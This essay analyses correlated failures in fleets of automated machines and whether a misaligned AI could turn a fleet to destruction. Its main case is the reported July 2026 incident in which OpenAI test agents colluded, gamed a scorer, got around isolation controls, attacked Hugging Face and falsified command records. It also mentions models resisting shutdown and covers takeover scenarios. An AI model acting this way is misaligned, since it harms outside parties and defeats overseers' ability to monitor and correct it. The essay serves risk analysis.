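NERC found two main reasons. Inverters supplying about 700 MW had misread the distorted electrical wave and calculated that the grid's frequency had dropped below 57 hertz, the threshold below which they were set to disconnect at once. The true frequency never fell below about 59.9 hertz, against a normal 60. Most of the rest had paused because the voltage was briefly low. The inverters were working as designed, so inspecting any one of them would have found nothing broken.

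Larger events have followed. NERC's report *2022 Odessa Disturbance* describes a fault at a west Texas power plant in June 2022 that led to the loss of 2,555 MW of generation, including 1,711 MW from solar plants that responded badly to the fault. A similar but smaller event had happened in the same area 13 months earlier.

Electricity users can also disconnect at the same time. On 10 July 2024, lightning protection on a transmission line failed and caused six short circuits in 82 seconds, and about 1,500 MW of demand disconnected from the grid. NERC's *Incident Review* on voltage-sensitive loads (2025) traces this to data centres. Reuters reported that there were 60 of them, in northern Virginia. Their backup power systems counted voltage dips, and many were set to leave the grid after three within a minute. The repeated short circuits made them reach that limit at about the same time. Staff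 then had to reconnect them by hand, which took hours. The sudden surplus of power raised the grid's frequency and voltage, though not dangerously. NERC was concerned that the same settings could cause serious trouble as data centres grow.

These sites had different owners and no common controller. They fit the definition of a fleet only loosely, in that they reacted to the same signal in the same way. Counting the machines under each controller would therefore not have shown how many could stop together.

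### One model in every machine

Faults in a trained AI model are harder to find in advance than faults in ordinary code. Engineers can read a coded rule such as "disconnect below 57 hertz", but they can't read a neural network and list the scenes it will misjudge. They discover those scenes through testing or on the road. In July 2026 the robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software because smoke might confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*). Smoke is a worrying trigger because a large fire can expose many cars in a fleet to it at once.

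Someone could also cause such a failure deliberately. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) noted that carefully crafted false data can make neural networks misidentify inputs with high confidence. It added that widely used networks shared this weakness and that no complete fix was known at the time. If every machine runs the same network, an input that fools one will probably fool the others under the same conditions.

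Using models from different companies reduces the risk of simultaneous failures less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 language models, which are AI systems that produce text. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors. The study did not test machines on roads or in mines, but operators who rely on language models to plan for a fleet would have reason to expect similar overlap in errors.

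### Shared firmware and shared keys

If a maker ships every unit with the same weakness in its firmware, the software built into a device to run its hardware, an attacker who learns to break into one unit can break into them all. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) surveys research on the four-legged robots used in industrial inspection and emergency response. One maker's entire fleet had weaknesses in its credentials, the secrets that prove who may give orders. Another maker gives each robot its own cryptographic key, so a key stolen from one should not open the rest. Researchers have also demonstrated an attack that can spread from robot to robot. The survey relied on public documents, which may leave out protections that the makers keep private.

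A hostile takeover changes the calculation more than any other shared cause. An accidental flaw causes a failure only when something triggers it, and the triggers usually occur at different times in different places. Attackers can enter machines one by one over months and then make them all act at the same moment. Past failure rates don't help in estimating β for a hostile takeover.

### When common cause and cascade combine

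Common-cause failures and cascades need different defences. Removing any one of the solar inverters in California before the fire would not have kept the others running, because the disturbance reached each of them directly. In a cascade, each failure leads to the next, so preventing one failure can protect the machines that would have failed after it. Spare machines and reserve capacity can therefore stop a cascade, but a spare that runs the same software as the machine it replaces does little against a common cause.

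Large accidents often contain both. At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, described what followed in *9 August 2019 Power Outage Report* (2020). The control software of an offshore wind farm, Hornsea One, responded badly to the disturbance, and its turbines cut their output by 737 MW almost at once. A steam turbine at a gas-fired power station also shut down automatically, for separate reasons. About 150 MW of small generators disconnected because the disturbance falsely triggered protection meant to disconnect them when their part of the network becomes isolated.

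Together these losses exceeded the roughly 1,000 MW of reserve the operator held. The grid's frequency fell fast enough to trigger another common protection setting, which disconnected about 350 MW more. When the gas-fired station then lost another turbine, the frequency dropped to 48.8 hertz, against a normal 50, and automatic equipment cut off about 1.1 million customers to save the rest of the grid.

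The low frequency also affected the railways. About 60 electric trains from the same family, running in and around London, shut themselves down when the frequency fell below 49 hertz. Drivers could restart roughly half of them. The others had a newer version of the software that prevented drivers from restarting them, so each had to wait for a technician. Passengers were stuck for hours, although the grid operator had restored power to homes within about 45 minutes.

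The falling frequency spread the disturbance from one group of identical machines to the next, and many units within each group failed together because of what they had in common. Reserve capacity could have stopped the spread at the start, but it could not have restarted the trains, because the problem was a rule that their software shared.

### Does a shared fix make up for a shared fault?

Defenders of software fleets can reply that the same connection lets engineers correct one machine's mistake in all of them, whereas other drivers learn nothing from a careless human driver. For example, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on 20 April 2026. The same day, the company used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when all 3,791 cars could drive, without any owner having to take a car to a garage.

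But someone has to notice the fault before it can be corrected. The first known school-bus event was on 22 September 2025, and the corrected software did not reach the last car until 17 November, eight weeks later. Police issued 12 citations in connection with the flaw, including one on 14 November, during the rollout of the correction. A fault that harms people in its first minutes would do so before anyone could notice and correct it.

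The correction may also fail to fix the fault. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's school-bus remedy had failed, because most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said every car had the remedy. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

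The roadworks problem also came back. Waymo finished installing its June remedy on 29 June. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that on 5 November three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone on a Californian freeway. The state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving elsewhere. It then filed two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for manual traffic control. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes them as covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, but it was still working on a remedy for them when it announced the recalls.

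Something similar happened at California's solar plants. After the Blue Cut fire, the inverter maker added a delay so that its inverters would no longer disconnect when they briefly misread the grid's frequency. When another fire caused short circuits in October 2017, NERC found no repeat of the false frequency readings, so the fix had worked. The grid lost about 900 MW of solar power anyway, partly because the inverters still paused at low voltage and partly because many reacted to very short voltage spikes, which the earlier inquiry had not identified as a cause.

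Some failures also stop machines from receiving the correction. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in a little over an hour, but computers that crashed on starting could not always stay connected long enough to download the replacement, so technicians had to go to many of them and repair them by hand. Restoring about 99 percent of the affected systems took ten days. An attacker who controlled a fleet would probably block corrections deliberately.

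The reply is therefore strongest for faults that do little harm at first and leave the machines able to receive commands. It is also stronger for a restriction, such as keeping cars off flooded roads, than for new driving software. New software can introduce another shared flaw, whereas a restriction only narrows what the machines may do, although even that can harm people who depend on them. Sending new software to every machine at once saves time but repeats the conditions of the CrowdStrike failure. Waymo installed its school-bus correction in stages over 12 days, during which some of its cars still had the old fault.

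## Could a misaligned AI turn a fleet to destruction?

An AI system with the wrong aim could turn a fleet to destruction only if five conditions held together:

1. The AI has an aim that damage serves, or one that ignores damage.
2. It reaches the fleet controller.
3. It can command the physical process competently.
4. Enough machines act together.
5. People and independent safeguards fail to stop it.

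No publicly known event has met all five conditions. Recent incidents and experiments each bear on only one, and evidence that one condition can be met is easy to mistake for evidence that all five could be met together.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against this mistake. They consider much larger disasters than a fleet of trucks running out of control, asking how AI might contribute to human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human influence, but their method works at any scale. They say that anyone who proposes a route to catastrophe should explain separately what fails first, how the failure spreads, why the protective barriers don't hold, and why recovery is impossible. They do not estimate any probabilities.

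The five conditions can be written as a product:

*P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅*

Here *p₁* is the probability of the first condition, and each later *p* is the probability of its condition given that the earlier ones hold. If every factor were 10 percent, *P* would be 1 in 100,000. At 50 percent each it would be about 3 percent, and at 90 percent each it would be 59 percent. Nobody has measured these factors for a real fleet, so the formula can't provide an estimate. People who judge each condition in isolation and then multiply will probably get a number that is too low, because one ability can satisfy several conditions. An AI that is good enough with software to break into a fleet controller is also more likely to work out the machines' commands and to mislead the staff.

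### An aim that ignores damage

A misaligned AI could turn a fleet to destruction without being hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a system may acquire resources or freedom of action because they help with its task, although not every capable AI would necessarily do this. At a mine, a scheduling AI scored only on ore delivered might keep the trucks moving through a hazard because every stop lowers its score.

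That example is invented. The best real evidence about AI systems' aims comes from July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's makers had included some impossible tasks by mistake.

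OpenAI invited the evaluation organisation METR to investigate. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

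Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company, and METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the hidden data without solving their tasks. But in their written reasoning, they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the data, so they looked for ways to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

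Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, and they joined anyway. OpenAI accepts that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Harming Hugging Face was not the purpose of the attack, and nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents valued damage for its own sake. Their behaviour is fairly good evidence that current systems can have an aim that ignores damage, which is the second half of the first condition.

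This case may not generalise far. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, cite the report's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. One of them argues that the test itself was a major cause, because an agent that expects to score zero has nothing to lose by cheating. The software that schedules haul trucks isn't told to break into anything. It might still have a target it can't meet safely, such as a daily tonnage set for dry roads, but it is unknown whether an AI would respond to that as the agents responded to impossible tasks.

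OpenAI limited the investigation to certain dates and questions, and could redact non-public information from the report. The investigators had no access to the internal model behind most of the activity, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though METR calls these agents often unreliable. Some of the LessWrong commenters conclude that nobody should call the report independent. METR says in the report that it took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, and that the report notes any redaction important to its conclusions. The basic facts are not in much doubt, since OpenAI admits the attack, but conclusions about the agents' motives are less certain because they rest on a partial reading of what the agents wrote.

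### Reaching the fleet controller

The simplest way for an AI to gain control of a fleet is for the operator to put it in charge. Today's fleet controllers are mostly narrow programs, but operators may have commercial reasons to give more of the controllers' work to general-purpose AI. *Project Pilot*, a study of AI models flying drones by Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, predicts that once models become reliable enough, there will be strong pressure to treat human oversight as a cost instead of a safeguard. It points to programming, where people at first approved nearly every step an AI took and within months let it carry out long tasks with little intervention. Mine operators might move more slowly, because a collision is usually harder to undo than a mistake in a program.

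An AI without permission to control a fleet would have to break into the systems that run it. OpenAI reports that its agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of its research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Those were ordinary computer systems, and operators often put further barriers between such systems and the operational technology that controls their machines. The UK AI Security Institute found that one advanced model completed a simulated attack on industrial control systems in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

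The second condition is therefore plausible by either route, but the two routes need different defences. Better network security would not stop an AI that the operator has installed and authorised to command the trucks.

### Moving a machine in the real world

Most research on the third condition uses small robots. In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's hand controller, then with its own program, and finally without any human steering. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

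Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude rejected the easiest way to connect because of wrong information online, and made so little progress that the organisers gave them a hint. That team was quicker, however, at writing a program to steer the robot and at tracking its position. Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself, although the one programmed with Claude's help could find the ball and push it around.

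At one point the team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds. The other team's table was less than five metres away, and the robot headed straight for it. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off, but no one could physically restrain a 600-tonne truck. The aim was harmless and every component worked, but the people giving the command had misjudged the distance.

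Anthropic notes that this was one experiment with two teams on one day. The participants used Claude every day at work, so working without it probably slowed the second team more than it would have slowed people who had never relied on it.

Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, in place of a human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, gave the first instruction and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model averaged nine minutes and 35 seconds over three trials, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. The model used in the first round had failed at these tasks when it worked alone.

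Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but didn't control the push well enough. People control the push by watching where the ball goes and correcting their next movement. Ilie and colleagues expect that the model could succeed with more time and additional software. One of their researchers, who had more robotics experience, programmed the robot to fetch the ball.

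In *Project Fetch*, the robot's own software moved its legs. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested how language models perform when they handle more of the movement themselves. They gave several companies' models control of simulated legged robots, a simulated arm and one real four-legged robot. At the lowest level of control, the model set the force in each joint, and at the highest it gave general directions to a separate network already trained to move the robot.

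When the models drove the joints themselves, they mostly failed. No model ever got a humanoid robot to stand up from a collapsed position. With direct control of an arm, the best model completed 5.5 percent of its kitchen tasks, and several completed none. The models are also too slow to balance a legged robot in real time, which takes about 83 commands a second, because they can manage at most one every two and a half seconds. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation between commands, so a real robot would have done worse.

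The models did much better when they only gave directions. The best model scored 54 out of 100 at steering a four-legged robot through eleven navigation tasks, including a maze. That is still poor, and the models had particular trouble remembering a layout and working out where the robot was.

Models showed similar weaknesses in the drone experiments. In *Project Pilot*, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs tested 15 models on finding and following a person with a drone inside an office. They split the job into five parts, ran each in simulation, and compared the models with software people had written with AI help. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched that software on four of the five parts in at least one of ten runs, but its average across the runs matched on only three. It could not build an accurate map of the office, and when it flew a real drone, it mistook a wall for a doorway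 and steered into it.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* reports that small, openly available models navigated well but often failed to follow the required procedure or to end the task. An AI that can move a fleet's machines but doesn't reliably end its task could cause accidents even if its goals were not misaligned.

These results probably underestimate how much damage an AI could do through a fleet. A haul truck's onboard software handles the steering and braking, so an AI in the fleet controller would only have to give directions, which is what the models do best. Causing damage can also take less skill than useful work. For example, dropping a plate doesn't require the accurate grip and careful release needed to put it on a stove.

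However, each experiment tested one robot at a time, so none measures how well a general-purpose model would direct dozens of trucks that share roads and get in one another's way. The robots were also off-the-shelf machines in warehouses, offices and simulations. A chemical plant has its own layout and procedures, and an AI might have to understand them before it could do anything worse than shut the plant down.

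### Enough machines at once

When a single controller runs the fleet, the fourth condition nearly follows from the second, and the machines do not need to communicate or agree on anything.

Giving each mine its own controller makes it much less likely that an AI could take over every truck, but only if the controllers don't share the same weaknesses. Suppose 20 mines have 50 trucks each, and an AI has an even chance of taking over any one controller. If success at one mine had no bearing on success at the others, the AI would take over all 1,000 trucks about once in a million tries. If all 20 controllers had the same weakness, so that whatever worked at one worked everywhere, it would take over all the trucks half the time. The AI would gain 500 trucks on average in both cases, but it would be about half a million times as likely to gain all of them in the second.

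Several copies of an AI might also work together across controllers. Cooperation between agents was the most surprising part of METR's findings. Most of the agents' messages shared ways of cheating, and dozens or hundreds of agents joined large projects that no human had assigned. One agent did much of the organising. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all task assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

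*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood researcher who took part, attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and names an internal OpenAI model as the main one involved. Most of the agents were therefore probably copies of the same model, which may have helped them reach similar conclusions about what to do. The same could happen if a mining company ran one model in the controllers of all its mines, and more widely still if one model ran much of an economy.

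The way the agents communicated is the part of this that carries over best to machines. They used a shared service that was designed only to supply them with software. Many fleets also share update servers and cloud services. Two fleet controllers on separate networks could still communicate if both fetched files from the same place and could leave traces there.

Other parts apply poorly to fleets of machines. Hundreds of software agents can work on the same distant server at once, whereas a truck can hit only what its roads lead to. A driverless truck in a desert pit may have nothing to hit but rock and other trucks. A failed attempt by a software agent uses little computing time, and the agent can try again a minute later, but a truck that has gone over an edge can't try again, and the wreck alerts the control room.

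The 1,200 agents were also a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. A small minority can be enough to attack a server, because only a few of them need to succeed. But a plan that needed most of a fleet to act at the same moment would probably fail if only a few percent of the controllers took part.

### Getting past people and safeguards

OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents started their main message board on 8 July and began the attack on 11 July. Activity fell sharply early on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. METR doesn't know why those runs ended, so it is not clear that anyone stopped them on purpose.

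The agents also interfered with their own records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, they made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases METR saw were small, obvious tests of the method. The agents also tried to rewrite older records, but METR found no transcript that they had altered at the source. Greenblatt says they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, because their main target was the scorer. That is only partly reassuring, since a falsified log misleads its readers whatever its purpose. The equivalent in a control room would be a screen showing trucks as parked when they were moving.

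At least one agent refused to take part. According to LessWrong commenters' paraphrase of the report, it called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. About 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack, but not all of them refused, because some had finished before it began. Training might make such refusals common enough to rely on, but they were not in July 2026. In separate tests, some models have resisted being shut down.

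None of this shows that an AI could defeat the protections around heavy machinery. Assessing the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside METR's remit, and the company had deliberately reduced some of them. A fleet can also have protections that don't exist for software agents on a server, such as an emergency brake with its own wiring. An AI would have to defeat the brake as well, or find a way to do harm that the brake doesn't prevent. The fifth condition could therefore be easy to meet at a site where the fleet controller can override everything else, and nearly impossible at one where independent equipment limits what the machines can do.

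### Are millions of robots a software update away?

Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots may be one software update away from serving an adversary, either a hostile state or a "rogue AGI agent". Their warning includes answers to Sienicki and Sienicki's first two questions. The first action is a malicious instruction to the robots, and it spreads through a weakness that many of them share. They answer the third question much less fully. They note that robots would vastly outnumber the officials responsible for overseeing them, but they do not explain why the robots' built-in limits and their operators' emergency stops would fail at so many sites at once.

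Differences between industrial sites are a real obstacle to attackers today, because an attack built for one mine might not work at another. But AI may remove this obstacle faster than any other. In *Project Fetch*, Claude's biggest advantage was in connecting to unfamiliar hardware, and the newer model needed minutes for work that had taken people hours. If models become equally good with industrial equipment, differences between sites will only slow an attacker down. However, *Project Fetch* was an easier test than a real attack would be, because the robot was a commercial product with plenty of information about it online, and nobody was trying to keep the model out.

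A second objection is that robots can't yet do much. An index by Anthropic, summarised on the *Project Pilot* page, estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but can do only 0.3 percent of them at a competitive cost. Vermeer and colleagues' worst cases need robots that move freely, have skilful hands and carry enough computing power to run AGI. Millions of such machines do not exist. The objection is strong for those cases, but it doesn't apply to specialised machines that are already dangerous, such as haul trucks and chemical valves, which don't need hands.

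Hostile people may be the more likely cause. Vermeer and colleagues don't say whether people or AI pose the greater risk, but the first condition gives some reason to worry more about people. Criminals and hostile states already have reasons to cause damage, and people have already hijacked robot vacuum cleaners, though only to shout abuse through them. No AI is known to have set out to destroy anything physical. The attack on Hugging Face narrows this difference between people and AI, because no person told the agents to carry it out. A hostile person who lacks technical skill could also get it from an obedient AI, which would count as a takeover by people.

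Vermeer and colleagues themselves provide the best argument against alarm. They think the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing practices for securing computer-controlled machines could mitigate those risks if properly applied. Some of their suggested measures would each weaken one of the five conditions. If robots accepted wireless commands only from authorised controllers, an AI would find it harder to take them over. If they could receive new software only while stationary and wired to an approved charging station, a malicious update would reach fewer of them at once, but urgent fixes would also take longer to reach them. If makers gave robots only the strength, speed and computing power the job requires, a hijacked robot could do less harm.

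Much depends on whether people apply these measures properly. OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to keep them isolated. The measures also protect better against an intruder than against an AI that the operator has put in charge, because that AI's commands would come from an authorised controller. Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning AGI from the systems that control mobile robots and using narrower AI there instead. They admit that such bans would be hard to enforce, since malicious builders could ignore them and there might be too many robots for inspectors to check.

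## What would change if machines ran and built most of industry?

People still build, repair and power every autonomous fleet. If all the driverless haul trucks failed tomorrow, mines could hire drivers and order new trucks from factories that employ people. Operators can also limit the harm a fleet could do by not buying more machines. Both safeguards would weaken if machines ran most of industry and built one another. Nothing like this has happened, so the arguments rest on calculation and conjecture.

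### Factories that build factories

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how machines might come to run and build most of industry. They expect AI to automate thinking before it automates physical work, and physical production to then grow in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It might watch them through cameras and microphones, advise each of them as they work, and reorganise whole firms. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, raising output roughly tenfold in total. The gains then stop because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

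In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A company that doubles its factories today also has to find twice as many people to staff them. If robots do the work, the factories can make their own workforce, and the larger workforce can build more factories. The network of factories as a whole would reproduce by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, although no single robot would copy itself.

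The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning atomic-scale machines that could build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar think machine populations might eventually double in days or weeks, because small things tend to be quicker to build and fruit fly populations can double in days. This is the weakest part of the argument. Flies eat food that other organisms have already grown, but a solar-powered factory can't double until its panels have generated as much energy as it took to make them, which takes roughly a year with today's panels.

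They make two estimates of how long the first doubling of robot numbers would take. Both assume today's machinery and cheap AI that can control robots as well as people control their bodies. One estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their physical capital, so if all their output went into new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

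The other estimate starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that replaces a labourer earning $40,000 a year. If the robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive, its work is worth $240,000 a year and it pays for itself in five months. Doubling that fast would mean building new factories in weeks, at great expense, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would also replace paid planning and engineering. The calculation values the robot's work at today's wages, which millions of competing robots would push down.

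Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note. In the main text they estimate that the first doubling would take around a year, but their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The most recent doubling in the number of robots took six years.

Later doublings of the robot population could come faster as robots became cheaper to make. One estimate, based on cost trends in other industries, is that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the population. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, would take five and a quarter years instead of the nine years needed at a constant growth rate.

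### A doubling every year?

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an article for AI Frontiers, reaches a similar figure from much more detailed data. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The US government's tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each one holds. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computers and assumes that all output goes back into production. Each industry's output must then cover three uses:

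*x = Ax + Dx + gBx*

Here *x* lists what every industry produces in a year. *Ax* is what the industries use up to make it, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment needed to grow at rate *g*. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest *g* at which such an economy can keep growing. The economy's doubling time is about 0.69 divided by *g*.

In a more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder adds complications one at a time. These figures assume that plants run around the clock, with breaks for maintenance:

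| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Growth depends more on the price of automation than Binder suggests in the article. He writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in his technical figures, robots ten times as expensive and ten times as much computing lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18.

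Binder's estimate and Davidson and Hadshar's are also not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest one of their methods, and Davidson commented on Binder's drafts. Both analyses use American data on capital and assume that AI can do all the work.

A doubling every year would not start at once either, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. In the second part of the series, Binder calculates the fastest route from the present economy to the fast-growing one. He measures the economy's size by its energy output, because everything needs energy and power plants are slow to build. If investors put half of output into growth and new capital took half a year to start working, energy output would first double after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. The calculation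 assumes a planner who always makes the right investments, which no real economy has, but it also holds technology constant. In the third part, Binder allows production methods to change and estimates doubling times of four to eight months.

### What could slow it down

The argument depends on robots that can do the work. Binder thinks robot hardware is already good enough and lacks only a competent controller, because people have used remote manipulators for skilled tasks since the 1940s. But people accepted slow manipulators for handling radioactive material because nobody could safely do it by hand, whereas a robot industry would have to work at factory speed. Berman and colleagues found that today's language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, and Binder agrees that current AI is not close to doing everything people do.

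A few tasks that resist automation might not matter much at first. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could support a 20-fold expansion. This works only if they can learn the remaining task, which could take years to master.

A shortage of one component could be a bigger problem than a shortage of workers. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of settlements in space, notes that robots can install imported equipment long before they can make its active parts, and that spare steel can't replace missing motors or electronics. On Earth, the scarce part might be advanced chips, as a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested. Binder doubted this because chips make up a small share of the capital required, but he accepted that his tables could miss such a bottleneck within a larger industry.

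Raw materials look like a smaller obstacle. Mining is about 1 percent of output, so even much poorer ores would slow growth only slightly. Oil is the exception, since the cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. At present costs, switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years.

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects to forecasts built on models in which each extra unit of capital yields as much as the last. Binder's tables are built on the same kind of assumption, that twice as many factories make twice as many goods. This is reasonable for a second car plant, but less so for a hundredth plant that needs a site with water, a port and a grid connection.

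Construction time is easier to include. If new buildings took an average of two years to become useful, the doubling time in the second row of the table would rise from 11 months to 17. Permits and lawsuits, which the tables don't cover, can take much longer. They give governments many chances to slow growth, because each mine, power line and factory needs land and, in most countries, permission. Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth but doubts that it would stop it, since a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than one that didn't. This is a serious argument, but it is a prediction about how states would compete, and the tables provide no evidence for it.

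Industry's progress in this direction can be observed. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) describes four regimes, from one in which robots exist only because human-run industry makes them to one in which the robot population sustains and multiplies itself. The world is clearly in the first. The paper also separates robots outnumbering people from robots being able to build themselves. A count of robots is therefore a weaker measure of the feedback than the share of their parts, and of the machines that make those parts, that factories produce without human labour.

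### A shock with no way back

This growth would not harm anyone by itself, and cheap machine labour could make most people much richer. In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how it might end badly. In the first half of his story, people use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, and the measurements gradually stop tracking what people care about. For example, a safety system might learn to reduce reported accidents instead of actual accidents. As industry becomes harder to understand, people become less able to correct such problems.

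In the second half, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Early on, their best strategy is to be useful, so people give them more to run. Eventually people depend on automated systems so heavily that they could not recover if many failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes some systems to fail. These failures start a chain reaction by changing conditions for other systems, which share the weakness that their training did not prepare them for the change. The influence-seeking systems also no longer gain anything by behaving well.

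Christiano doesn't specify how much dependence is too much. One rough test is to compare how long it would take to restore essential machines with how long people could manage without them. Suppose 60,000 machines distribute a region's food, and a fault stops them all until a technician visits each one. If 200 technicians each restart ten machines a day, the work takes 30 days, and a six-week stock of food is enough. If the fleet then doubles three times with no new technicians, recovering from the same fault takes 240 days, and the food runs out first. If robots did the repairs, the fleet could grow without this problem, unless the fault disabled the repair robots too.

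The dependence matters even if no AI seeks influence, because an ordinary software fault could kill people through hunger or cold. Such a disaster might not be permanent, since survivors could rebuild without machines resisting them. Christiano's more permanent outcome also requires influence-seeking systems, which would remain in charge afterwards.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explains why delegation might become impossible to reverse. If people had handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop them from taking it back.

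One objection is that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a collapse, and so would have reason to prevent one. This depends largely on whether they expect to keep their influence under human rules. They also might not need a joint plan to take power. When China's central government broke down in the 1910s, many military commanders became warlords without agreeing to do so.

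Some readers took the story in *What failure looks like* as gentle. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that its wording hid the role of robot armies. Paul Christiano, who wrote the post, agreed that "lots of obvious destruction" understated the end state, but he thought people would have lost control well before any such army appeared. He also wrote that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

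One breakdown can already disable many services that seem unrelated, as happened when Amazon's cloud service failed on 20 October 2025 (Woods, 2025, *When AI Agents Misbehave*). Azure and Cloudflare had similar outages within about a month. These outages are evidence that many services depend on the same systems, but not that people have lost the ability to recover, because engineers restored the services. Operators could measure how close they are to losing that ability by switching off the automation for a day and seeing whether staff can still run the essential parts by hand.

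### Firms that use up what people need

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, imagines a catastrophe without a sudden shock in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that manages staff better than human managers do, and companies that refuse fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, property, construction and utilities, trade mainly with one another because they can negotiate faster. Robots do their building, so together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside firms. Each firm roughly aims to maximise production in its own industry.

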